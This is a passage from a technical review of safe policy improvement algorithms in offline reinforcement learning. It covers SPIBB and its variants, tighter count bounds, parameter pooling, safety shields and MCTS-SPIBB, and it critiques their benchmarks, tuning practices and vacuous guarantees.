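This matters most when an action has many possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability. After N observations, the estimated probabilities typically differ from the true ones by a total of 7.9/√N. The two-successor margin is smaller than this, at 5.7/√N, while the standard margin is 12.5/√N. The published argument doesn't seem to establish that the new thresholds are high enough, though they may be, because other parts of the proof are very loose and errors in different outcomes partly cancel.

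In later work, Engelen and colleagues call the beta bound the best currently known and use it to calculate permitted losses in their experiments.

### Three environments, three thresholds each

Even 16 million observations per pair is far too many for an experiment, as Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore worked backwards from thresholds small enough to use:

1. Pick a standard threshold by hand, such as 100 on the gridworld.
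2. Calculate the loss that the standard theorem permits at this threshold.
3. Find the thresholds at which the two new theorems permit the same loss. Here they are 55 and 27.
4. Run SPIBB with each of the three thresholds.

The 2023 tests used the 5×5 gridworld, the Wet Chicken river and a larger environment called Resource Gathering, from a 2008 paper by Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan. In Resource Gathering, the agent moves around a 5×5 grid, picks up gold and gems, and brings them back to its home square. Some squares hold enemies, who attack with probability 0.1 when the agent steps there. Farama's *resource gathering*, a small public version, tracks only the agent's position and whether it is carrying gold or a diamond, and gives a reward of −1 if an enemy kills the agent. The version in the 2023 tests also tracks how much the agent has collected, which brings it to 376 states.

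Wienhöft and colleagues used the 2019 baseline for the gridworld. For Wet Chicken, they trained a policy with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and made it stochastic with a softmax. Scholl and colleagues had designed their Wet Chicken baseline by hand, so the two sets of results on that environment are not directly comparable.

The Resource Gathering baseline is the optimal policy, altered to take each non-optimal action with probability 0.00001. Taken literally, this leaves almost nothing to improve, because with γ = 0.95 and three non-optimal actions per state, the change would lower the policy's value by at most about 0.06% of the range of possible values. The paper nevertheless describes SPIBB as improving on this baseline, so the baseline used may have been weaker than described.

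The thresholds were as follows. The last column gives the permitted loss as a multiple of V_max, calculated with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1 and before subtracting any predicted improvement:

| Environment | Standard N∧ | Two-successor N∧ | Beta N∧ | Permitted loss / V_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 55 | 27 | 56 |
| Gridworld | 200 | 110 | 67 | 40 |
| Gridworld | 400 | 219 | 146 | 28 |
| Wet Chicken | 60 | 34 | 10 | 73 |
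| Wet Chicken | 120 | 67 | 36 | 52 |
| Wet Chicken | 180 | 101 | 61 | 42 |
| Resource Gathering | 600 | 43 | 12 | 76 |
| Resource Gathering | 800 | 57 | 25 | 66 |
| Resource Gathering | 1,000 | 71 | 37 | 59 |

Wienhöft and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times per dataset size and reported the mean, the 10%-CVaR and the 1%-CVaR. Both new thresholds let SPIBB approach the optimal policy with less data than the standard one, and the beta threshold needed the least. On the gridworld, SPIBB with the beta threshold started to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. On all three environments, the reduction in dataset size roughly matched the reduction in the threshold.

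Basic RL was again unreliable, with CVaR values well below the baseline at several dataset sizes in every environment. The paper reports no comparable failures for SPIBB at the lower thresholds, but its 1,000 runs are weaker evidence of safety than the 100,000 runs of 2019. In Resource Gathering, Engelen and colleagues used a baseline that deviated from the optimal action much more often, and some of their runs fell below it even with a higher threshold of 200. The drops were larger for a variant of SPIBB that pools data from several state-action pairs.

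### What an equal guarantee means at these settings

Returns lie between −V_max and V_max, so no policy can lose more than 2V_max. Every permitted loss in the table is at least 14 times this maximum, so the bounds are vacuous. For Resource Gathering, they would be vacuous even if γ were 0.

The three versions of SPIBB have the same guarantee, but it doesn't rule out any level of performance for any of them. The experiments therefore just compare SPIBB at three thresholds, and the curves would look the same even if the new theorems were false. Laroche and colleagues had already found on the gridworld that SPIBB improves sooner with a lower threshold, and they didn't need a new theorem to choose one.

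Matching vacuous guarantees can remove SPIBB's protection. At the threshold of 10 from the earlier benchmarks, the standard theorem bounds the loss on the gridworld at about 179. The beta formula gives a bound of only 80 even with no data, because an interval for a probability can't be wider than 1. The matching beta threshold is therefore zero, which turns SPIBB into Basic RL. By this reasoning Basic RL would be as safe as SPIBB, although it was unreliable in the same experiments.

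The matching beta threshold is zero for any standard threshold below about 50 on the gridworld and Wet Chicken, or about 540 on Resource Gathering. The lowest hand-picked values, 60 on Wet Chicken and 600 on Resource Gathering, are just above these limits, which inflates the apparent reduction. On Resource Gathering, the beta threshold was 50 times lower than the standard one at the first setting and 27 times lower at the third. At ζ = 0.1 and V_max = 1, where the guarantee would be meaningful, it is 18 times lower.

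Wienhöft and colleagues' argument for their bounds doesn't depend on these runs, though. If the proofs hold, the bounds give the same guarantee with fewer observations. An 18-fold saving would be substantial, but it isn't enough to make the guarantee usable on these environments. With 376 states, the beta bound still requires about 19 million observations of a state-action pair. If the baseline takes an action once in 100,000 visits to a state, as in the description of the Resource Gathering baseline, collecting that many would take about 1.9 trillion visits.

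## Adding knowledge of the environment to SPIBB

Even with the tighter proofs, SPIBB needs millions of observations per state-action pair because it learns every transition probability separately. But people often know something about an environment before they collect data. Engelen and colleagues use knowledge of which actions share the same probabilities, and Galesloot and colleagues use knowledge of which states are dangerous and how the states connect.

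### Pooling counts

Engelen and colleagues describe the environment as a parametric MDP, in which formulas replace the transition probabilities. For example, an action might succeed with probability p and fail with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown. If two state-action pairs have the same set of formulas, parametric SPIBB adds their counts together. It uses the pooled counts to estimate the probabilities and to decide which pairs pass the count threshold.

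In Resource Gathering, an enemy attacks with the same probability wherever the agent meets one. Suppose the data contain four ways of stepping onto an enemy square:

| Move | Tries | Attacks | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 11 | 9% |
| B | 60 | 7 | 12% |
| C | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All four pooled | 200 | 20 | 10% |

With a threshold of 200, plain SPIBB copies the baseline for all four moves. Parametric SPIBB can depart from the baseline on all of them, and it no longer treats move D as risk-free.

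The algorithm pools two actions only if their whole sets of probability formulas match. For example, if one action has outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, and another has outcomes with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q, the algorithm does not pool them, although both depend on p. Separate estimates of p might not fit together into a valid set of probabilities.

Engelen and colleagues argue that SPIBB's safety proof still holds because pooling only merges identical experiments. This is true of a single step, but the proof also needs data on what happens afterwards, while the policy follows the baseline through rarely visited states. Plain SPIBB can't choose move D more often than the baseline does until the data contain 200 examples of it and of what followed. Parametric SPIBB can do so after five examples, or even none. If D leads to a part of the map with little data, the pooled count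 doesn't show how good that part is. The published argument doesn't seem to cover this case.

### Pruning actions before looking at the data

The second technique removes actions that no optimal policy would take. For each state, it calculates the return that the agent can guarantee even if every action has its worst possible outcome. It also calculates the highest return that could follow each action. If an action's highest possible return is lower than the return the agent can guarantee in that state, the action cannot be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are.

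Suppose the courier could also go home, with a reward of −1. The worst case on the main road is being stuck in traffic forever, with a return of 0. Going home is worse than that, so this game-based pruning removes it without any observations. The shortcut stays because its best case has a return of 1.

If going home had a reward of 0, it would tie with the worst case on the road, and a further rule would deal with the tie. Every attempt at the road has some chance of success, so a courier who keeps trying will eventually deliver the parcel. The road's true return is therefore above 0, and the algorithm can still remove going home.

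A more powerful version also uses the formulas. Suppose one route to a prize passes an unreliable gate once, and another passes two such gates. They succeed with probabilities p and p², so the first is better whenever 0 < p < 1. Game-based pruning can't detect this because either route might succeed or fail. Proving such inequalities requires an automatic solver. Engelen and colleagues tried this on a single state-action pair in the gridworld. The solver Z3 took six hours to show that the pair could not be removed, and another solver, cvc5, had not returned an answer after twelve hours. They therefore left this version out of the main experiments.

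### Where the large savings come from

Engelen and colleagues tested pooling and game-based pruning separately and together, with 1,024 runs for each dataset size. The threshold was 200 everywhere, with a second test at 1,000 on Rock-Paper-Scissors. The baseline was always the optimal policy with random errors added:

| Environment | States | Actions | Parameters | Baseline's error rate | Pooling helped | Pruning helped |
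|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | 50% | Yes | No |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | 20% | Yes | No |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | 5% | Yes | No |

The first four are established benchmarks, although in this gridworld, unlike in the 2019 version, a slip is equally likely in each of the three unintended directions. Rock-Paper-Scissors is new. The agent plays 20 rounds and gets 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponent has a 0.4 probability of playing the move that would have beaten the agent's previous move, and a 0.3 probability of playing each of the other two.

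Engelen and colleagues report that pruning reduced the data required by up to two orders of magnitude, and that pooling reduced it by more than two orders of magnitude on the gridworld and Rock-Paper-Scissors. On Taxi, combining pruning and pooling worked best. Their estimates of the savings come from the performance curves, but a rough count shows that they are plausible.

On the gridworld, all 100 state-action pairs depend on one parameter, so any 200 decisions, such as ten trajectories of 20 moves, are enough for every pair to pass the threshold. Without pooling, the 100 pairs need at least 20,000 decisions in total, and more in practice because the baseline visits some cells much less often than others.

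In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's previous play, so pooling leaves essentially three groups. The baseline rotates through the three plays, so each group gets about six observations per game and all three pass the threshold after about 32 games. Without pooling, each of the two inferior plays in a state needs 200 observations. The baseline chooses each of them 2.5% of the time, so this takes 8,000 visits to the state. If a game visits each state at most once, this requires at least 8,000 games, 250 times as many as with pooling.

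The baselines make plain SPIBB look especially slow. Each baseline is an optimal policy with errors, so it can only be improved by removing the errors, and plain SPIBB must observe a bad action 200 times before dropping it. Π≤b-SPIBB can drop a rare action much sooner if its estimated value is low. The comparison did not include Π≤b-SPIBB, so part of the reduction in the data needed might have been possible without knowledge of the environment.

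### Pooling made the worst runs worse

As in Resource Gathering, some runs on Taxi and Rock-Paper-Scissors fell below the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling. Engelen and colleagues explain that when estimates are pooled, one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs.

For example, suppose a route has ten risky steps, and the estimated risk of each is typically off by 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is about 6 points. If all ten steps share one estimate, the total error is 20 points. The same threshold therefore gives less protection with pooled counts than with separate ones.

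Engelen and colleagues state that parametric SPIBB is guaranteed to do at least as well as plain SPIBB, but this was not true of the worst runs. Raising the threshold to 1,000 on Rock-Paper-Scissors reduced the drops while keeping most of the data savings. At that threshold, three pooled groups still need only about 160 games.

Engelen and colleagues also point out that all the drops were within the loss permitted by the beta bound. For Rock-Paper-Scissors, the permitted loss was 41.4 points with a threshold of 200 and 19.1 with a threshold of 1,000. But average returns range only from -0.1 to 0.1 points per round, depending on the policy. Over 20 rounds, the expected returns of any two policies differ by at most about 4 points, so both bounds are vacuous.

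### What the comparison with plain SPIBB shows

Parametric SPIBB requires advance knowledge of which probabilities are equal, and pruning requires knowledge of which transitions are possible. Plain SPIBB was given neither, so the experiments show how much this knowledge helps, not that one algorithm makes better use of the same information.

They also don't show how much SPIBB itself contributes once the knowledge is available. On the gridworld, pooling leaves a single unknown number, and even Basic RL might do well with a pooled estimate of it. Engelen and colleagues compared their methods only with plain SPIBB, not with Basic RL, Soft-SPIBB, DUIPI or earlier methods that exploit other kinds of structure. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) presents one of these earlier methods, which covers the case where the user doesn't know the structure beforehand.

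Another open question is what happens when the supplied knowledge is wrong, since all the experiments used correct formulas. Suppose the data contain 190 visits to one enemy square, with 10 attacks, and 10 visits to another, with 5 attacks. If the user wrongly declares the two risks equal, the pooled estimate is 7.5%. Both squares pass the threshold, and the algorithm treats the second as fairly safe although half the visits to it ended in an attack. More data of the same kind would not correct the error.

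### Avoiding unsafe states with a shield

Parametric SPIBB still aims only to avoid performing worse than the baseline, which does not prevent accidents, as the example of the courier and the ditch showed. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a shield, a rule that blocks actions judged too dangerous.

The user has to supply the transition graph (which transitions are possible), a set of unsafe states and a set of target states. The algorithm then builds the shield in three steps:

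1. It estimates each transition probability from the data and puts an interval around it. The margin is √(log(2/δ_T)/(2N)), where N is the number of observations of the action and δ_T is the permitted error probability divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For each action, it calculates the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. It assumes that the agent makes the safest choices from then on, but that every true probability lies at the least favourable point in its interval.
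3. It blocks the action unless this worst-case probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

One of the test environments is Frozen Lake, an 8×8 grid of slippery ice with holes. With three outcomes per action and an overall confidence of 90%, the margin is about 2.2/√N. Suppose an action next to a hole has a true risk of 5%, and every other outcome is completely safe. If the observed frequency matches the true risk, and we ignore a small correction for the prior, the shield with θ = 0.2 works as follows:

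| Tries | Falls | Highest plausible risk | Worst-case success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27% | 73% | Blocked |
| 400 | 20 | 16% | 84% | Allowed |

With only a few tries, the interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The shield then blocks any action that could lead into a hole, provided the agent has an alternative that can't. On small datasets, its decisions therefore depend mostly on the transition graph and the list of unsafe states rather than the data.

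When no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest one and any others within a margin κ of it. For Wet Chicken, Galesloot and colleagues give κ as 0.05 in the main text but 0.5 in the appendix. The larger value would block very few actions in such states.

### The shield changes the baseline

The algorithm also removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. If the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the shield blocks the first, the new probabilities are 0, 0.54 and 0.46. SPIBB falls back on this shielded baseline when data are scarce. An action that the original baseline took 1% of the time can therefore become almost as likely as the alternative, even if hardly any data support it.

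This weakens the original SPI guarantee in two ways. First, the new policy has to match the shielded baseline, which may be worse than the original. Second, the proof requires data from the policy SPIBB falls back on, but here the original baseline collected the data.

The two kinds of safety can also conflict. Suppose the courier's main road had a small risk of ending in the ditch, and a completely safe detour had a return of only 0.3. Plain SPIBB would keep to the road, with a return of about 0.8. With little data, the shield would block the road, and the courier would have to take the detour. This avoids the ditch but lowers the return to 0.3.

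### What the shield guarantees

With 90% confidence, every action that meets the threshold leaves the agent with a way to reach the target at a risk of at most θ. The policy doesn't have to follow it, and the shield doesn't count risks the agent has already survived. Suppose an action has a 15% risk of an accident and otherwise returns the agent to a safe state. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows this action every time. An agent that takes it ten times has an 80% chance of an accident.

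*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this problem with shields that judge one action at a time. Methods that instead track earlier risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can enforce a limit on the total risk without restricting some safe policies. In the paper's example, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a disastrous action, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the states is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield has access only to the state the agent has reached, so it can't distinguish between these policies.

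### Results with and without the shield

Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB and DUIPI with and without a shield on four environments, with 1,000 runs each. All versions estimated the baseline from the data. Shielded DUIPI gives blocked actions a value of minus infinity.

| Environment | States | Unsafe states | Target | N∧ | θ | Random share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Five traps | Goal | 3 | 0.2 | 50% |
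| Wet Chicken | 26 | Waterfall | Edge of the waterfall | 7 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Holes | Goal | 3 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Caught by a ghost | Goal | 3 | 0.01 | 50% |

The last column follows from the published formula and settings. The 95% for Wet Chicken is surprisingly high, since the 2022 baseline for that environment acted at random only 10% of the time.

The experiments used datasets of different sizes, measured in steps for Wet Chicken and in trajectories for the other environments. On small datasets, the shielded versions generally had better means and 1%-CVaRs, with larger gains in the CVaR. The effect was strongest on Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, the shielded policies had returns just above zero on small datasets, so they mostly stayed out of the holes but rarely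 reached the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

The advantage of shielding mostly disappeared with enough data. On random MDPs, the shielded policies started with slightly negative returns, because many actions there can eventually lead to a trap. In some environments, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some that the shield had correctly blocked.

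On Wet Chicken, the safety requirement is questionable because it counts as met once the boat reaches the edge of the waterfall. From there, as calculated earlier, the boat has a 14% to 45% chance of going over on the next step, even if the person paddles back at full power. The shield does not account for this risk when evaluating an action that takes the boat to the edge.

Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by the return rather than by counting visits to unsafe states. Rewards were negative in unsafe states and zero or more elsewhere, so a policy with a negative return must sometimes reach an unsafe state. A policy can also be unsafe with a positive return. For example, if the goal were worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that fell into a hole 30% of the time and otherwise reached the goal would have a return of 0.4, ignoring discounting. The negative rewards also mean that avoiding unsafe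 states usually improves the return, so these tests provide little evidence about cases where safety and return conflict.

### Is the shielded comparison fair?

As with parametric SPIBB, the unshielded algorithms did not have the extra information. They had to learn about dangerous states from the rewards in the data, while the shielded versions had this information from the start. The shield also had a lot to correct, since the baselines chose at least half their actions at random. On small datasets, where SPIBB mostly copies its baseline, much of the gain probably comes from shielding the baseline rather than from improving it afterwards.

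Galesloot and colleagues did not include a shielded version of Basic RL, which would have shown how much SPIBB adds. They also left out RaMDP, R-MIN, the Soft-SPIBB variants and parametric SPIBB. Neither study tested Decision Points RL, a newer algorithm from *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2025) that changes the policy only where the data are dense.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) later studied the same type of shield, but let the agent collect new data and updated the shield as it learned. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, cautious shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield then kept it on that route because there was too little data to show that the alternatives were safe. Letting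 the agent occasionally try blocked actions reduced this problem, but an offline algorithm can't do that.

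## How test design affects the rankings

The experiments described so far differ in almost every part of their design. The table compares them and adds a study of much larger problems. That study, *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023), introduced MCTS-SPIBB, a version of SPIBB that computes its policy only for the states an agent reaches.

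| Study | Environment | States | Baseline | Dataset sizes | Runs | Algorithms | Settings | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | Gridworld | 25 | Softmax over optimal values | 10–10,000 trajectories | 100,000 | Basic RL, HCPI, Robust MDP, RaMDP, SPIBB | Best in true environment | Mean, CVaR |
| Laroche and colleagues | Random MDPs | 50 | Optimal policy made worse | 10–2,000 trajectories | 100,000 | Same | Best in true environment | Mean, CVaR |
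| Nadjahi and colleagues | Random MDPs, two goals | 50 | Same | 10–2,000 trajectories | 100,000 | Same, plus Soft-SPIBB | Best in true environment | Mean, 1%- and 0.1%-CVaR |
| Simão and colleagues | Random MDPs | 50 | Same, known or estimated | 10–2,000 trajectories | 250,000 | Basic RL, RaMDP, SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB | N∧ = 7, ε = 0.5 | Mean, 1%-quantile |
| Scholl and colleagues | Random MDPs, two goals | 50 | Same | From 10 trajectories | 10,000 | Nine | Best in true environment | Mean, 1%-CVaR |
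| Scholl and colleagues | Wet Chicken | 25 | Hand-written, 10% random | One trajectory of varying length | 10,000 | Nine | Best in true environment | Mean, 1%-CVaR |
| Wienhöft and colleagues | Three | 25–376 | Optimal or learned policy with errors | Varied | 1,000 | Basic RL, SPIBB | N∧ by hand, then from theory | Mean, 10%- and 1%-CVaR |
| Castellini and colleagues | Gridworld, SysAdmin | 9 to 34 billion | One per environment | 2–10,000 trajectories | 20 | Basic RL, SPIBB, MCTS-SPIBB | N∧ = 5, 20 or 50 | Mean, 15%-CVaR |
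| Engelen and colleagues | Five | 25–1,321 | Optimal policy with errors | Varied | 1,024 | SPIBB with and without extra knowledge | N∧ = 200 or 1,000 | Mean, worst runs |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Four | 26–117,649 | 50–95% random | Varied | 1,000 | SPIBB and DUIPI, with and without a shield | N∧ = 3 or 7 | Mean, 1%-CVaR |

### Tuning in the true environment

Laroche and colleagues trained a policy with every setting on every dataset, calculated its return in the true environment, and reported the settings that did best. They state in their reproducibility checklist that they needed no validation set because they tested in the true environment. With 100,000 runs, luck can hardly have affected the choice of settings. But a real user has only one dataset and cannot calculate these returns, and so cannot choose settings this way.

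This kind of tuning most helps the methods that are most sensitive to their hyperparameters. In the gridworld search, RaMDP worked well at only one of 21 values of its penalty coefficient κ, so a user who picked a value at random would have had about a 5% chance of getting the published performance.

Unequal tuning can also affect a comparison. When Laroche and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiment with data from a random policy, SPIBB with a threshold (N∧) of 10 or less was not fully safe on the smallest datasets. Their 1%-CVaR chart for that experiment uses N∧ = 20. RaMDP kept κ = 0.003 from the earlier experiment and no longer improved on Basic RL, so part of SPIBB's lead there may be due to better tuning.

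Using one setting for all conditions can also lower an algorithm's ranking, because the setting may not suit every condition. SPIBB with a threshold of 0 is the same as Basic RL, and so is Soft-SPIBB with an unlimited budget. If Basic RL beats either of them, the setting was wrong for that condition. For example, SPIBB with a threshold of 10 lost to Basic RL on random MDPs with a weak baseline. A user who knew that the baseline was weak could have lowered the threshold.

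Tuning on the random MDP benchmark is closer to what a user could do in practice, because every run has a new environment and the researchers choose one setting for the whole family. Someone with a rough simulator could tune in the same way. In contrast, the researchers tuned and tested on the same environment for the gridworld and Wet Chicken benchmarks.

### Why κ ranges from 0.003 to 2

The κ chosen for RaMDP was 0.003 on the gridworld in 2019, then 0.05 on random MDPs and 2 on Wet Chicken in 2022. The largest value is about 670 times the smallest. Most SPIBB thresholds lie between 3 and 20, except for the much higher ones in the studies by Wienhöft et al. and Engelen et al., and a threshold of 50 on SysAdmin.

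Part of the 40-fold difference between the 2022 values of κ for random MDPs and Wet Chicken comes from the scale of the rewards. RaMDP subtracts κ/√N from a reward, so if all rewards were ten times as large, κ would have to be ten times as large too. Returns lie between 0 and 1 on random MDPs and between 0 and 80 on Wet Chicken. As a share of these ranges, the values of κ are 5% and 2.5%, which differ by a factor of two. Count thresholds, DUIPI's ξ and Soft-SPIBB's ε don't depend on the scale of the rewards. The chosen values of ξ differed by a factor of five, and those of ε for Approx-Soft-SPIBB by a factor of two.

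Units can't explain the gap between κ values of 0.003 and 0.05, though, because Nadjahi and colleagues and Scholl and colleagues both used random MDPs with two goals, each worth 1. In the first study, RaMDP stopped heading for the goal once κ reached 0.0035. In the second, RaMDP had one of the two best means with κ at 0.05, about 14 times as high.

The two RaMDP implementations almost certainly differ. The 2019 script appeared to penalise the goal, because it used 0.00001 as a placeholder for empty counts. With κ = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.05/√0.00001, or about 16, so RaMDP would never enter a goal worth 1. The 2022 version evidently did not have this problem.

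The narrow range of useful penalties on the small benchmarks may have led Laroche and colleagues to later search too low a range on the helicopter task, where the final reward lies between −1 and 10. They expected the best κ to be larger there than on the gridworld and tried values up to 0.1, but RaMDP stayed far below the baseline. Scaling the 2022 values to the helicopter's rewards gives a κ of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, above the range they searched. RaMDP might have failed anyway, since the helicopter task also needs a neural network, which introduces its own errors.

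Even so, I expect N∧ to be easier to set than κ, because setting it too high does little harm. SPIBB's policy approaches the baseline as N∧ rises, so a user who cannot tune it can pick a high threshold and lose only some of the possible improvement. Raising κ instead moves RaMDP's policy toward whatever collects the smallest penalties, which on the gridworld meant never reaching the goal.

### Choosing settings from the data alone

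A user without access to the true environment has to judge candidate policies by the recorded data. Scoring them in the estimated model doesn't work, because Basic RL's policy is by definition the best one in that model. The user would always choose a threshold of zero, however unreliable the data were.

HCPI's importance sampling would avoid this. A user could hold back some trajectories, train a policy with each setting on the rest, and compare the policies on the held-back data. But the estimates are noisy, and picking the highest one favours policies whose returns were overestimated. If 21 settings gave equally good policies, and the errors in their estimated returns were independent and normally distributed, the winner would look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Thomas and colleagues tested only one candidate on their held-back data to avoid this.

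Holding back data to compare settings is also harder when there is little of it. A user with 50 trajectories who reserved a fifth would have 40 left for training and only ten for the comparison. The large benchmarks of 2019 and 2022 did not choose κ, N∧ or ε using held-back data, so their rankings apply to algorithms whose settings are already well chosen.

### Where the baseline comes from

Scholl and colleagues added random actions to their hand-written Wet Chicken policy. Without them, the data would have contained at most one action per state. SPIBB would have copied the baseline, and Basic RL would have had no other observed action to choose, so the two would have tied. A company with a deterministic controller needs data from another source, which Π_b-SPIBB's safety proof does not cover.

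The baseline's type of randomness also matters. Under a softmax baseline, some actions stay rare even in very large datasets. The Wet Chicken baseline instead takes each less favoured action 2% of the time, so the chance that such an action has occurred exactly once is 37% after 50 visits to a state and below 1% after 350. Basic RL should therefore become safe sooner with a baseline like Wet Chicken's, at least in states that the agent visits often.

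Most of the other baselines are optimal policies with errors added, so their rare actions are usually bad. A hand-written policy, however, may rarely take the best action. Suppose the usual action in some state is worth 0.6, and an action that the baseline takes 2% of the time is worth 0.8. If Π≤b-SPIBB drops the better action after one bad outcome, it loses only 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 in that state. An algorithm that fails to switch to the better action loses nearly 0.2. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB needs about 500 visits to the state before it can switch, whereas RaMDP can switch after a few good outcomes.

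If this reasoning is right, value-penalising methods should have higher means when the baseline has systematic gaps, and the results fit this. Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean on the original random MDPs with a strong baseline. RaMDP overtook it when the environment had a second goal that the baseline ignored, and also had the highest mean when the baseline was the hand-written Wet Chicken policy. But other things changed between these experiments, including how much the baseline could be improved. A cleaner test would keep the environment and the baseline's return fixed and vary only the kind of mistakes the baseline makes.

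### Who ran the tests

Researchers with their own method to promote ran nearly all of these comparisons. Laroche and Tachet des Combes, two of SPIBB's three authors, also co-wrote the papers on Soft-SPIBB and estimated baselines. Scholl and colleagues introduced Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which performed best in the SPIBB family. Steffen Udluft, one of those colleagues, had also helped develop DUIPI and Wet Chicken.

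This doesn't mean the results are biased. DUIPI had one of the worst means on Wet Chicken, and the authors published that result. Laroche and colleagues also searched widely for good settings for the competing methods. The more likely problem is that researchers check their own algorithms more carefully than their competitors'. The apparent goal penalty in RaMDP and the possibly wrong terminal state in Robust MDP are both faults that less careful checking could miss.

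Later studies repeated parts of the earlier ones. Scholl and colleagues confirmed on random MDPs that Approx-Soft-SPIBB does better than the original SPIBB algorithms. Wienhöft and colleagues again found Basic RL unreliable on the gridworld. Castellini and colleagues reran the 2022 Wet Chicken benchmark with 10,000 runs per dataset size and found that MCTS-SPIBB performed about as well as SPIBB. Castellini and colleagues call this state-of-the-art performance, although the original SPIBB algorithms had been the weakest of their family in that benchmark.

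In each of these repeats, the researchers also introduced something new that they wanted to perform well. The repeats are still useful checks, particularly on Basic RL, whose failures several groups have now observed. But a repeat that reuses the original code can't detect mistakes in that code. The problem with κ was noticed only because two implementations gave very different results.

The number of runs also affects which failures a repeated experiment can detect. Castellini and colleagues used 20 datasets of each size in their safety tests, and Basic RL fell below the baseline only on the smallest ones. In the 2019 tests, which used 100,000 runs, it was still unsafe on much larger datasets. These results are compatible, because an algorithm that fails on 1% of datasets has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. SPIBB had no failures in the 20-run tests, but this only shows,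 with 95% confidence, that its failure rate at each dataset size was below about 14%.

### Larger problems

SPIBB calculates a policy for every state, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. MCTS-SPIBB plans only from the agent's current state, using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures from that state with the estimated model and concentrates on the promising ones.

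The search has to respect SPIBB's constraint at every simulated step. Take the earlier state with four actions, where the first and last are under-observed and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. MCTS-SPIBB works as follows:

1. In 30% of simulated visits on average, it takes one of those two actions, in the baseline's proportions.
2. In the other 70%, it chooses between the second and third actions. It prefers the one with the higher average return so far, plus a bonus for having been tried less often.
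3. After the last simulation, it gives the whole 0.7 to whichever of these two has the higher average, and keeps 0.1 and 0.2 for the others.

Castellini and colleagues prove that this policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. With a limited number, the search adds an error that SPIBB's safety bound doesn't cover. In tests on small gridworlds and a seven-machine version of SysAdmin, the average difference from SPIBB moved towards zero as the number of simulations rose from 100 to 10,000.

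In SysAdmin, an agent looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at a time. Each machine fails with probability 0.05 per step, and more often if its neighbours are down. Every additional machine doubles the number of states. On a laptop, standard SPIBB handled up to ten machines, and a version based on dynamic programming handled up to twelve, or 4,096 states. MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline even with 35 machines and 34 billion states. It took about 12 seconds per decision with 4,000 simulations, and it repeats this computation as the agent moves from state to state, whereas SPIBB computes its policy once.

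The size of problem SPIBB can handle depends heavily on the implementation. Castellini and colleagues found that all the older algorithms ran out of memory on Wet Chicken grids larger than 60×60 (3,600 states). Yet Galesloot and colleagues ran SPIBB and DUIPI on a version of Pacman with 117,649 states. A full table of transition probabilities between that many states would take hundreds of gigabytes, so their program presumably stored only the transitions that can occur.

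Making an algorithm faster doesn't reduce the data it needs. The 35-machine test used 5,000 trajectories. If each had 15 steps, as in the smaller SysAdmin tests, the data covered at most 75,000 states, or about two in every million possible states. In all other states, MCTS-SPIBB has to copy the baseline. It could still improve on the baseline because the test episodes all started in the same state, so the states near that one mattered most. Castellini and colleagues attribute the weaker results on larger networks to the falling share of actions that pass the threshold.

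Two later studies extend this work. *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) adds SDP-SPIBB, which makes the dynamic programming more scalable, and tests it alongside the earlier algorithm in four domains. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) considers teams of agents, including delivery drones. It splits the model into parts that each involve only some of the variables, so it can handle problems too large for the earlier methods.

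The SysAdmin tests with more than 12 machines provide little evidence of how SPIBB compares with its competitors, because they included only MCTS-SPIBB and the baseline, not RaMDP, DUIPI or Soft-SPIBB. Extrapolating from the small benchmarks is also risky, because a larger environment usually has more state-action pairs with little data. This makes policy-restricting methods more cautious and gives value-penalising methods more chances to pick an action whose results in the data were good only by chance.
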